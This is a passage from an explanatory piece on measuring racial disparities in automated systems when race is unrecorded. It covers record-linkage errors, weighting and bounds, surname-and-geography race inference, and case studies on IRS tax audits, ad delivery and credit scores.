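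Adding a full birth date removes most of these errors. Requiring stronger evidence for common surnames also helps, but it increases missed matches. In the stress test by Lam and colleagues, this requirement cut false matches from 1.8% to 0.6% but raised missed matches from 10.8% to 20.3%.

### Weighting the users who were linked

An auditor can partly correct for missed matches by giving more weight to linked users who resemble the unlinked ones. The usual weight is 1 divided by the chance of being linked. In the app example, each linked settled user counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 people, and each linked mover counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The 450 settled Black users count as 500 people and the 200 movers also count as 500, so the weighted error rate is 20%. The weighted rate for white users is 14%, which restores the 6-point gap.

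This method requires the auditor to know from the log which users have moved, including unlinked users. It also assumes that linked movers have the same error rate as unlinked movers of the same race. It can't help if the auditor has linked no movers, because there is then no one to represent them. When the chance of a link is very small, each linked person represents many others, and the estimate becomes unstable.

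The Census Bureau researchers tested weighting on earnings, where they could check the results against the survey's figures for everyone. In a presentation of early results, Raze, Perales and Landivar (2024) reported that weighting usually reduced the error from using only linked workers but didn't always remove it. Weights based only on sex, age, race and ethnicity made the error worse for Hispanic workers. A fuller set of weights also used facts such as citizenship, English ability, education and recent moves, which a company's log seldom contains. The 2026 version of the study also tested entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the linked sample's averages match those of the full sample, and concluded that both approaches can reduce the error.

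The census researchers knew everyone's race from the survey, so they could calculate how often they linked each group. But an auditor who uses linkage to learn race doesn't know the race of unlinked users, so the weights can't adjust for linkage rates that differ by race.

Suppose the auditor links 30% of Black movers and 60% of white movers. The log shows only that 270 of the 700 movers (39%) have a link, so the auditor gives every linked mover the same weight. Weighting raises the measured gap from 2.1 points to 3.1, still only about half the true gap.

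### Using the match probabilities

Auditors usually link each user to the record with the highest match probability, or to none if every probability is too low. They then treat doubtful links as certain. Suppose each of 100 users has a 60% chance of being a particular Black voter and a 40% chance of being a white voter with a similar name. Labelling all 100 users Black would be wrong for about 40 of them.

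Counting the user as 0.6 of a Black person and 0.4 of a white person also hides the gap. Among 100 such users, the app would fail 20% of the 60 Black users and 14% of the 40 white users, or 17.6% overall. Because this method splits every user and every mistake between the groups in the same proportion, both groups get an error rate of 17.6%.

*Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* tested prior-informed imputation, which combines the match probabilities with the relationships between variables in the linked data. If the combined evidence for a candidate record's value is strong enough, the method accepts that value. Otherwise, it estimates the value statistically. This gave less biased results than taking the best match when match rates were low, or when mistakes in names and numbers affected one group more than others.

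The method needs accurate match probabilities. The study calculated them from pairs whose true status was known, and describes its comparison as a best case. Probabilities from the Fellegi–Sunter model can be badly wrong when fields such as address and surname are related, as in the earlier example of twins.

An auditor can't easily estimate the rates of false and missed matches without a set of confirmed matches. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) argues that doing so is probably impossible in general. In *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021) trained a linkage model on matches confirmed by fingerprints. The model was considerably more accurate than earlier methods, especially for women and minorities. Few auditors have users' fingerprints, but identity numbers for a sample of users could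 serve the same purpose.

### Repeating the audit at several cut-offs

A simpler check is to vary the match probability required for a link and see whether the gap changes. Raising this cut-off produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, so a large change in the gap suggests that linkage errors affect the result.

The opposite conclusion isn't safe, as the app example shows. Assume that false matches at the lowest cut-off attach a random user's race.

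| Cut-off | Settled users linked | Movers linked | False links | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Medium | 90% | 40% | 0% | 4.2 points |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 15% | 4.6 points |

The true gap is 6 points, but an auditor who compared the medium and low cut-offs would find that the measured gap hardly changed and might settle on about 4.5. It hardly changes because lowering the cut-off brings in more movers, which widens the measured gap, but also adds false matches, which shrink it.

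*Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data* found something similar in real data from rural Tanzania, where it compared automated links with a set of confirmed ones. At the lowest cut-off, up to 40% of the matches were false, which weakened the association under study. Higher cut-offs left more people out and made the estimates less precise, and no cut-off removed the bias entirely.

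Varying the cut-off also can't bring in people who aren't in the government file, such as recent immigrants missing from a voter roll.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't want to assume anything about unlinked users can calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. Reporting this range when the data can't determine a single value is called partial identification.

In the example, the auditor linked 650 of 1,000 Black users and found 105 errors among them. The other 350 could have had anywhere from 0 to 350 errors, so the Black error rate is between 10.5% and 45.5%. The auditor linked 800 of 1,000 white users and found 96 errors, so the white error rate is between 9.6% and 29.6%. The gap, measured as the Black rate minus the white rate, is therefore between −19.1 points (10.5 − 29.6) and 35.9 points (45.5 − 9.6).

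The range is 55 points wide, the sum of the 35% of Black users and the 20% of white users without a link. To narrow it to 10 points, the two groups' match rates would have to average 95%. Adding more users at the same match rates would not narrow it.

The calculation also requires the total numbers of Black and white users, which an auditor who relies on linkage to learn race may not have. If the log records the system's mistakes, however, the auditor knows that 139 of the 550 unlinked users had an error, but not their race. The possible range depends on which of these facts the auditor has.

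| What the auditor knows about the 550 unlinked users | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| How many are Black and how many are white | −19.1 | +35.9 |
| That, and how many had errors | −13.0 | +14.8 |
| Only how many had errors | −15.1 | +23.0 |
| Neither | −31.7 | +42.6 |

Every range includes zero, so without further assumptions the auditor can't tell which group the app serves worse. But the extremes of each range are implausible, because they require the app to fail every unlinked user of one race, or as many as the log allows, and no unlinked users of the other.

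The range narrows a lot if the auditor knows the group totals and makes the modest assumption that, in each group, unlinked users have an error rate between one and two times that of linked users. The gap must then be between 1.8 and 9.8 points, so the app serves Black users worse. A reader who thinks the ratio could be three can redo the calculation.

The bounds above cover only missed matches, and false matches would widen them. Raze and colleagues listed bounds of this type among the next steps for their research. In a January 2025 working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, estimates of disadvantage among public school pupils were sensitive to what researchers assumed about people missing from administrative data.

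### What an audit with missing labels should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied a related decision, in which an auditor compares several methods of making a model fairer and recommends one. The experiments tested five methods on four prediction tasks, such as income and employment, using census survey data. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

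The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were hidden, and in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the second figure reflects more than randomness in the methods.

The one apparent exception came when Tomar hid every label and the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. Without labels, two of the fairness methods produced exactly the same results as ordinary training, so the audit chose among identical models by alphabetical order. Counting them as one model reduced the figure to 43.7%.

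One method sets separate decision thresholds for each group. In 94.2% of the cases where it reduced a gap by race or by sex, it made things worse for some combination of the two, such as women of one race. But the same thing happened in 55.0% of cases in a baseline comparison between two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Among the versions of the method accurate enough for an auditor to recommend, the figure was 61.7%, too close to the baseline to tell apart.

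Tomar proposes nine disclosures. Several concern the comparison itself, including which methods the auditor considered, whether any were identical and how much the result changes in a rerun. Others cover how many labels are missing, whether labels are missing more often for some groups, and how the model performs for combined groups and for whichever group it serves worst. New York City already requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to state how many people's demographic category is unknown.

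These experiments don't show that missing labels are harmless in a linked audit. Tomar hid the labels only while building and adjusting the models, and used all of them to measure the gaps and choose a method. An auditor who can't link a user to a record never gets that user's label, so the measured gap may be wrong.

If the log records errors, a linked audit could usefully report the system's error rates for linked and unlinked users, which can be calculated without knowing anyone's race. In the app example, the rate is 13.9% for linked users and 25.3% for unlinked ones, a clear sign that the audit has left out many of the people the app serves worst. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that linkage is harmless, because opposite patterns in two groups can cancel out.

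## Can inferred race do the job, with linked records as the check?

Inferred race can show that a gap exists and put limits on its size if the auditor also has a linked sample of people who stated their race. That sample shows whether errors in inferred race are related to what the system did. Without it, the same data can fit a large gap or a small one.

### From a name and address to a probability

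The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a census table of surnames with census counts for neighbourhoods. The probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The denominator adds up this product across all groups, so that the probabilities sum to 100%.

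Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, had a language model list typical Asian surnames. The list included Lee, yet most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The figures below, for someone called Lee, are invented. They treat P(g | r) as proportional to a group's share of the area divided by its share of the country.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people called Lee | 40% | 20% | 40% |
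| Share of the area's residents | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Share of the country's residents | 60% | 12% | 6% |
| First row × second row ÷ third row | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Probability for a Lee in this area | 29% | 59% | 12% |

This Lee is probably Black, although only a fifth of the people with that surname are.

An extension called BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each group's product by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f. If this person's first name is three times as common among Black people as in the other two groups, the probability that they are Black rises from 59% to 81%.

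Multiplying in this way assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. BIFSG assumes the same of first names. Neither assumption is quite true. Relatives share surnames and often live near each other, as Xin and colleagues point out. The census categories are also so broad that surname and location can be related within them. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. And the Census Bureau's table covers only surnames that at least 100 people have, so for anyone with a rarer surname the method falls back on the neighbourhood.

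When McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on North Carolina voters, the most probable race matched the race voters stated 76% to 80% of the time, depending on how precisely the researchers knew the address.

### What a single label throws away

Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white. About 40 of them are Black, but an auditor who assigns each person the most probable race will count all 100 as white.

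Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found that the labels in a widely used commercial voter file undercounted Black voters in North Carolina. The share labeled Black was 28.2% below the share who had stated that they were Black. Of that shortfall, 16.3 points came from the company's probabilities being too low and 11.9 from turning them into labels. Dong and colleagues advise auditors to keep the probabilities wherever they can. In Florida, according to Chasalow and colleagues, BISG labels overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities came within 1.4 points.

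Getting the head count right doesn't guarantee the right gap, however. A study of American tax audits shows what else an auditor needs.

### Two estimates of one gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The paper uses about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS picked 780,627 (0.53%) for an ordinary audit.

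They used BIFSG to calculate b, the probability that the main filer on each return was Black. The data on first names came from mortgage applications, the data on surnames came from the 2010 census, and the neighbourhood data covered areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They had all three for 73% of returns and used whatever was available for the rest. The average of b was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population.

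They then estimated the gap in two ways. Let Y be 1 for a return that the IRS audited and 0 for any other. The first estimate weights by probability, splitting each taxpayer between the two groups in proportion to b:

Black audit rate = Σ bY / Σ b

other audit rate = Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b).

The second fits a straight line to Y against b. The slope, which is the rise in the audit rate as b goes from 0 to 1, is the estimate of the gap.

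The two are closely related. Let B be 1 for a taxpayer who really is Black and 0 for anyone else. The true gap equals Cov(Y, B) / Var(B). If the probabilities are accurate, then

weighted estimate = Cov(Y, b) / Var(B)

regression estimate = Cov(Y, b) / Var(b).

The formulas differ only in their denominators. Because b is usually between 0 and 1 while B is always 0 or 1, b varies less than B, so the regression estimate is always further from zero.

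To see how each relates to the truth, split the covariance of Y and B into a part among people with the same b and a part between people with different values of b:

Cov(Y, B) = E[Cov(Y, B | b)] + Cov(Y, b).

Dividing by Var(B) gives

true gap = weighted estimate + E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B).

Splitting Cov(Y, b) by true race in the same way gives

true gap = regression estimate − E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

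The weighted estimate is therefore too low if, among people with the same b, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The regression estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher b more often. If both patterns hold, the real gap lies between the two estimates. If both are reversed, it still lies between them, but the regression estimate is the lower one. If only one holds, the real gap lies outside the range between the estimates.

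In an invented example, the IRS audits 160 of 10,000 taxpayers with a b of 20%, and 340 of another 10,000 with a b of 80%. The weighted estimate of the gap is 1.08 percentage points, and the regression estimate is 3 percentage points. Both of the following explanations fit the audit totals exactly.

| What drives audits | Audits of the 10,000 Black taxpayers | Audits of the 10,000 others | True gap (points) |
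|---|---|---|---|
| Only name and neighbourhood | 304 | 196 | 1.08 |
| Only race, or something tied to it | 400 | 100 | 3.00 |

If both play a part, the gap is somewhere in between.

### What the data allow without that condition

An auditor who assumes nothing about who was audited within each set gets a much wider range. If a share y of a set was audited and a share b is Black, then the share that is both is at least the larger of 0 and y + b − 1, and at most the smaller of y and b. Kallus and colleagues build their bounds by adding up these limits over every combination of name and place, and prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. In the example, Black taxpayers could have received all 500 audits or none, so the gap could be anywhere from −5 to +5 points.

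Elzayn and colleagues report that in the real tax data these bounds could not show which group the IRS audited more. This is a general problem with rare events. When the IRS audits one return in 200, nearly every neighbourhood has enough people of either race to account for all its audits.

The bounds are more useful when the available information almost determines race or the outcome. Kallus and colleagues got narrow bounds in a drug dosing study that used genetic data, but wide ones in a mortgage study that used location and income. Their method can also bound error rates if the log contains the true outcome.

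Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, extended the idea to cases where a company's customers and the census population don't quite match. They ran 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables, and the true gap was always inside the range of possible gaps. They also tried using the average of the possible gaps as a single estimate. Its errors cancelled out across the simulations but had a spread of about 15 percentage points, so an auditor assessing only one system could get an estimate that is far off.

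### The check against North Carolina voters

Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both parts of their condition to hold. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim certain tax credits for parents are more likely to be audited, so audit rates should differ by race even among taxpayers with the same b. Other research links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and audit rates are higher in parts of the lower income range, so audit rates should also vary with b among taxpayers of the same race.

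To test this, Treasury economists matched taxpayers to North Carolina's voter roll by name and address. They found a unique match for 47%, which gave about 2.5 million returns with a stated race. The economists did the matching separately from the main analysis and gave the other researchers only anonymised results.

The matched returns supported both parts. Among taxpayers with a similar b, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. Within each race, audit rates rose with b. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.01) and held when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

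The voter roll was needed here only to determine the signs of two relationships, not the size of the gap, which is an easier task than in most linked audits. Missed matches could distort a measured gap by half and still leave both signs correct.

Because the condition is met, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The weighting method estimates that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression method estimates a gap of 1.34 points. Black taxpayers therefore faced 2.9 to 4.7 times the audit rate of everyone else. The researchers got similar results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, and when they inferred race from neighbourhood alone, which avoids the assumption that names and places are independent.

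### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more

Around 70% of the gap in audit rates arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. About a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants far more often than other taxpayers. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the estimated gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

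Software selects most of these claimants for audit, and race is not one of its inputs. The estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level of unpaid tax, so the difference was not simply due to Black claimants owing more.

The IRS also audits a random sample of returns in great detail, which shows what an audit would have found on returns the software would never have picked. The researchers used these random audits to test other explanations by simulating different ways of choosing the same number of claimants.

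| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest unpaid tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the software looks for. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits usually come from mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and the random audits found these mistakes more often on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that the rules can stop someone from claiming the child of a partner they live with but haven't married, even if they help support the child.

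The last row comes close to what the IRS did. The agency's selection model is confidential, so this evidence is indirect, but public documents also describe its main programme for these audits as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. As with the health-cost algorithm described earlier, much of the gap comes from the choice of target. Prediction seems to widen it further, since the gap is larger when the software uses predicted overclaimed credits than when it uses the true amounts.

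Changing the target to total unpaid tax would find more unpaid tax, but at the current number of audits it would also raise the cost of auditing claimants almost tenfold. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, mainly because it takes more staff time.

All the percentages in the table rely on weighting by b. Where the North Carolina condition holds, this weighting understates the gap, so the gap between 3.00% and 1.04% is a conservative estimate.

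### When inferred race makes a gap too large

The car insurance study by Xin and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows the opposite error. They had the stated race of 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina postcodes. For premiums, they used monthly averages from a price comparison website rather than what the voters had paid. They assigned each voter the price for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postcode, with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord.

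The average premium was $2.66 a month higher for voters who stated they were Black than for those who stated they were white. The researchers then labelled each voter with the most probable race from BIFSG. Of those labelled Black, 73.9% were Black. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of the Black voters (280,480 out of 433,825) and labelled most of the other Black voters white.

To isolate the effect of mislabelling, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their stated race and compared the labelled groups again. Some people labelled Black were white, and some labelled white were not, so the two groups averaged $2.08 and 37 cents above the white baseline, respectively. The gap shrank to $1.71, as the mislabelling formula in the section on government records predicts.

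With the original premiums, however, the gap by inferred race was $3.42, twice what mixing alone would produce and 29% more than the gap by stated race.

In the tax example, if an auditor labels everyone with a b of 80% as Black and everyone with a b of 20% as not Black, the measured gap is 1.8 points. That is far above the true gap of 1.08 points if name and neighbourhood drive the audits, and far below the true gap of 3 points if race drives them. The labels divide people by neighbourhood more sharply than race does, because they tend to mark Black people in mostly white areas as white and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. Anything that varies between areas, such as the price of insurance, then looks more closely tied to race than it is.

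Chasalow and colleagues prove that inferred race labels always shrink the measured gap within a single area if names have no effect on the outcome among people of the same race there. Under that condition, only differences between areas can inflate the gap.

This also limits what the insurance study can show about real premiums. Its prices could vary only by postcode, age and sex, so race could affect them only through those three. Inferred race is therefore much more likely to overstate a gap here than in an insurer's own data, where premiums also reflect credit and driving history. Even in this study, inferred race raised the gap between Black and white voters but slightly lowered the gaps for Asian voters (from $2.04 to $1.77) and Hispanic voters (from $3.55 to $3.32).

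After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and each postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, the two methods still gave different gaps for Black voters, $1.74 by stated race and $2.27 by inferred race.

### Using surnames to correct the estimate

Keeping the probabilities instead of labels would not have been enough for the tax study, because weighting by them is accurate only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place.

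Suppose the two sets of taxpayers in the example had two different surnames but lived in the same area. Write x for the audit rate of Black taxpayers there and y for the rate of others. Then

0.2x + 0.8y = 1.6%

0.8x + 0.2y = 3.4%,

which gives x = 4% and y = 1%. With thousands of surnames there are far more equations than unknowns. McCartan and colleagues' method, called BIRDiE, fits them all together and keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

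One test of inferred race used the records of a million North Carolina voters, which listed both race and party registration. Black voters were far more likely than white voters to register as Democrats.

| Method | Gap in Democratic registration (points) |
|---|---|
| Stated race | 54.6 |
| Weighting by BISG probability | 24.1 |
| Most probable race | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |

Weighting understated the gap by more than half. Party registration is an especially hard case for it, because Black and white neighbours with the same surname often support different parties. The error would be smaller in an audit where outcomes differ less by race among such neighbours.

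BIRDiE's assumption fails if anyone acts on the names themselves, as a recruiter might when reading applications. It also fails if surnames distinguish subgroups within a race that have different outcomes, such as Americans of Indian and Vietnamese descent, whom the census counts together as Asian. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by likely national origin and repeating the analysis. If the estimate hardly changes, the second problem is probably small.

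For automated decisions, they say, ordinary weighting can be the better choice. People with identical inputs get identical decisions whatever their race, so weighting gives the right answer if the auditor calculates the race probabilities from everything the algorithm uses. In practice, an auditor would need to know how race is distributed across every combination of name, address, income and credit history. The argument also applies only to selection rates, because whether a decision was a mistake depends on the true outcome as well, which may differ by race even among people with identical inputs.

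### Advertising audits with inferred race

An advertising audit has to use race labels because Facebook returns only totals, so auditors can't attach a probability to each person who saw the ad. Imana and colleagues asked what would happen if auditors who don't have people's stated race inferred it to build their lists.

One study applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters and assigned people to a racial group when the probability for that group was above 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

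Suppose an auditor uploads a list of 10,000 people to Facebook, half labelled Black and half white, and runs two ads that each reach about 650 of them. Facebook shows the first ad to Black users 13% less often than it should and to everyone else 13% more often, but shows the second evenly. If the labels come from stated race, the Black share of viewers is 43.5% for the first ad and 50% for the second. That 6.5-point difference exceeds the roughly 4.5 points needed for statistical significance. If the labels come from race inferred by BISG, its errors shrink the measured difference to about 2.2 points, and the auditor doesn't detect the skew.

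Imana and colleagues prove that errors in the labels always shrink the difference in this design and can't create one where none exists. The proof assumes that Facebook's software responds to users' actual race, or to behaviour closely tied to it, and not to whatever caused BISG's errors. If the software instead responds to users' neighbourhoods, the labels could inflate the difference, as they did with insurance premiums.

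Their correction uses error rates measured on voters whose race is known to work out how strongly the platform must have favoured one group to produce the reported totals. It then estimates how many Black and white people saw each ad. In simulations with 10,000 people, it detected a range of moderate skews that the uncorrected test missed. But the correction enlarges random noise along with the measured skew, and it doesn't yet account for uncertainty in the error rates. A corrected result that is only just significant is therefore weak evidence.

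Raising the BISG cut-off from 50% to 70% also helps, lowering the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but it leaves fewer people to choose from. Meta uses the 50% cut-off in the system it built after its settlement with the Department of Justice. It isn't clear whether Meta allows for labelling errors when it measures the remaining skew.

### The case for inference and the case against

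The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used race inferred with BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over car loans to minority borrowers. The bureau had no stated race to use because lenders generally may not ask for race on such loans. Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee called the bureau's work "junk science" in the title of a report.

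Some research supports the critics. Lenders record race for mortgages, and Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which BISG made racial gaps look larger than they were. They also cite studies of loans in which inferred race made gaps look smaller. A regulator with only inferred labels can't tell which error has occurred and so can't defend an exact figure for how much borrowers lost.

The method can still be useful. In the tax study, the lower limit is nearly three times the audit rate of other taxpayers, and the linked voters gave good reason to treat it as a lower limit. A voter roll alone could not have covered 148 million returns, and a survey would have needed a very large sample to study an event that happens to one taxpayer in 200. The lack of a linked sample to show which way the guesses erred weakens the other cases more than the guessing itself does.

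### How far a check in one state carries

Error rates measured in one dataset can be wrong for another. Even within North Carolina, 74% of the people labelled Black in the insurance study were Black, compared with 50% in the advertising study, which didn't use first names and drew on a different sample of voters. The direction of the error can also change between states. Dong and colleagues found that labelling by the most probable race undercounts voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, but overcounts Black voters in Washington, DC, where they are the largest group. An auditor who corrected a national file with North Carolina's error rates would make it less accurate in some places.

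The tax study needed only two signs from North Carolina, and these seem more likely to hold in other states. Elzayn and colleagues repeated the check in six other states that record voters' race and got similar results, though match rates were much lower because the researchers had to compare 2014 tax returns with 2023 voter rolls. They also mention a separate working paper that found the same kind of gap in a national sample of tenants in tax-subsidised flats. Researchers can't run the voter check in states that don't record voters' race.

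Even in North Carolina, the signs did not hold for every group within the population. Among taxpayers who didn't claim the EITC, the researchers couldn't establish that audit rates rose with b within each race, and the true gap in the matched sample was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so the upper figure of 0.18 points for that group is not a reliable limit. The regression estimate may also fail as an upper limit for married couples who claim the credit.

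The other uncertainty is whether the 53% of taxpayers without a unique match differ from matched taxpayers with the same recorded traits. Reweighting can't rule this out. Frequent movers, for example, are hard to match and may also be more likely to have a disputed claim for a child. The IRS has audit results and b for unmatched taxpayers too, so it could partially test for such differences without knowing anyone's race, by comparing how audit rates rise with b among matched and unmatched taxpayers in North Carolina.

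## What have linked records shown about credit scores by race and age?

Linked records show that Black borrowers in the United States fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same credit score. But among people who keep up with their payments, Black people have lower scores than white people. The same data therefore support both the claim that the scores are biased in favor of Black borrowers and the claim that they are biased against them.

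Audits of credit scores make fuller use of record linkage than other audits of this kind, because the linked file holds everything an auditor needs for each person. The credit bureau has the score, which predicts how likely the person is to repay, and the later payment record, which shows whether they did. Government records add race and age.

### The Federal Reserve's 300,000 credit records

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how credit scoring affects different groups. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) used a random sample of 301,536 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. The sample included each person's credit records from June 2003 and December 2004. TransUnion sent names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration, which looked up each person's race, sex and date of birth and passed them to the Federal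 Reserve without the names. The Social Security Administration did not see the credit records, and TransUnion did not learn anyone's race.

The Social Security Administration found records for almost 80% of the sample, and for 90% of the people who had a credit score. About 2% of the sample had an implausible birth date, such as one implying that the person had borrowed before the age of 15. The researchers took this as a sign of a false match and discarded those people's demographic data.

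Race was recorded for nearly 97% of the matched people, but about 40% had reported it before the form offered Hispanic or Asian as a choice. The researchers used a model to estimate how those people would have answered the newer question, based on their birthplace, name, religion and neighbourhood. The model never changed anyone's recorded race from Black to white or from white to Black, so the comparison between Black and white borrowers depends little on its estimates, though the figures for Hispanic and Asian borrowers depend on them much more.

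Of the 232,467 people with both of the study's commercial credit scores, 36,352 had no usable race data. Their average score was 52.7, according to Federal Reserve tables, on a scale where the overall average is about 50. The people missing from the racial comparison were therefore not mainly low scorers, but nobody can tell whether the Black borrowers among them were typical of Black borrowers.

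### Predicted and actual default in 2003 and 2004

To compare different scores, the researchers converted each one to a rank from 0 to 100. On TransUnion's own score, the average rank was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. More than half of Black people were in the lowest fifth.

To check whether the scores were accurate, the Federal Reserve compared each group's default rate with the average for everyone with the same scores. Default here means being at least 90 days late or having a similarly serious payment problem.

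| Default by December 2004 | Expected for Black borrowers from their scores | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| On any account | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| On a newly opened account | 18.3% | 21.7% |

Black borrowers defaulted more often than their scores predicted, on all three scores and all five definitions of default tested. Asian borrowers and recent immigrants defaulted less often than predicted. For defaults on any account, adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood reduced the excess among Black borrowers only from 5.6 points to 4.7. Differences in interest rates and types of loan explained almost none of the excess.

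People under 30 had an average credit score rank of 34.3, compared with 68.1 for people aged 62 or over. Whether the younger group defaulted more than expected depended on what counted as default. Their rate of default on at least one account was 1.5 points higher than expected from TransUnion's score. On some measures, they did better than expected from VantageScore, which the three bureaus had developed together.

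The reason is that VantageScore predicts the chance that a randomly chosen account will go bad. On that measure, someone with one bad account out of ten counts as 10% bad, while someone whose only account goes bad counts as 100% bad. This lowers the scores of people with few accounts, who are disproportionately young. When the researchers judged VantageScore by the outcome it predicts, young people defaulted about as often as expected.

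### How lenders and critics could read the report

The Federal Reserve also tested whether facts in credit files act as stand-ins for race. Its staff built a scoring model and refitted it using only white borrowers. Any fact that had helped the model only by separating Black borrowers from white ones would have lost its weight, but scores barely changed.

A similar test with borrowers aged 40 and over did change the scores, because length of credit history was partly standing in for age. The original model scored people under 30 slightly higher than the age-neutral model did, and people aged 62 or over slightly lower.

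The mortgage industry welcomed the report. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Credit Scores not Proxies for Loan Discrimination, Says Fed Report* (2007) reported that the Federal Reserve had found scores to be predictive and not discriminatory, which might ease lenders' worries about using them.

Critics of credit scoring worried that ordinary-looking facts in a credit file could disadvantage minorities even if no lender intended it. Some objected to counting loans from finance companies, which Black and Hispanic borrowers use more. The report found that adding or removing those loans hardly changed any group's average score, which supported the industry on that point.

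But the refitted model could only rule out stand-ins for race, and it left the gap in average scores as wide as before. At the same score, Black borrowers paid about 0.39 percentage points more interest on a mortgage than white borrowers, or 0.26 points more after the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood and personal characteristics. Black and Hispanic applicants also seemed to be turned down more often, though the researchers inferred refusals from credit checks that were not followed by a new loan. The report had no data on wealth or employment, which might have explained these differences, so it could not show whether lenders discriminated.

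### Twenty-five million people

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the accuracy test in a much larger study, which linked a credit bureau's files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. One sample covers people born between 1978 and 1985 and includes their parents' incomes. The other is a random 1% of people of all ages. The credit bureau scrambled the social security numbers before sending its files, and the Census Bureau replaced them with its own anonymous keys. Race comes from what people reported in the 2010 census or, failing that, in an earlier census or a survey.

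The credit bureau and the Census Bureau agreed in advance which Social Security numbers the sample would cover, so anyone in the sample without a match has no credit file at that bureau. Researchers can't assume this in most linked audits, but here it let them count people without files directly.

The study still leaves out people who have no social security number, the roughly 5% of people the 2010 census missed, and the 7% to 10% of census records that never received a key. Census Bureau studies found that people without keys are more often Hispanic, poor or newly arrived.

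The score in this study is VantageScore 4.0, which runs from 300 to 850 and estimates how likely someone is to fall at least 90 days behind on an account within two years. By law it can't use race, income, address or age. Bakker and colleagues took people's 2016 scores and checked who had fallen that far behind by 2020.

| | Average score in 2020 | Seriously late by 2020, among people who scored 650 in 2016 |
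|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 39% |
| White | 719 | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 641 | 51% |
| Black | 621 | 61% |

The study followed people for twice as long as the period the score is meant to predict, so a high rate in the last column isn't by itself an error. The important comparison is between rows. A Black person with a score of 650 was about 30% more likely to fall seriously behind than a white person with the same score. The pattern remained among people with no late payments on file in 2016.

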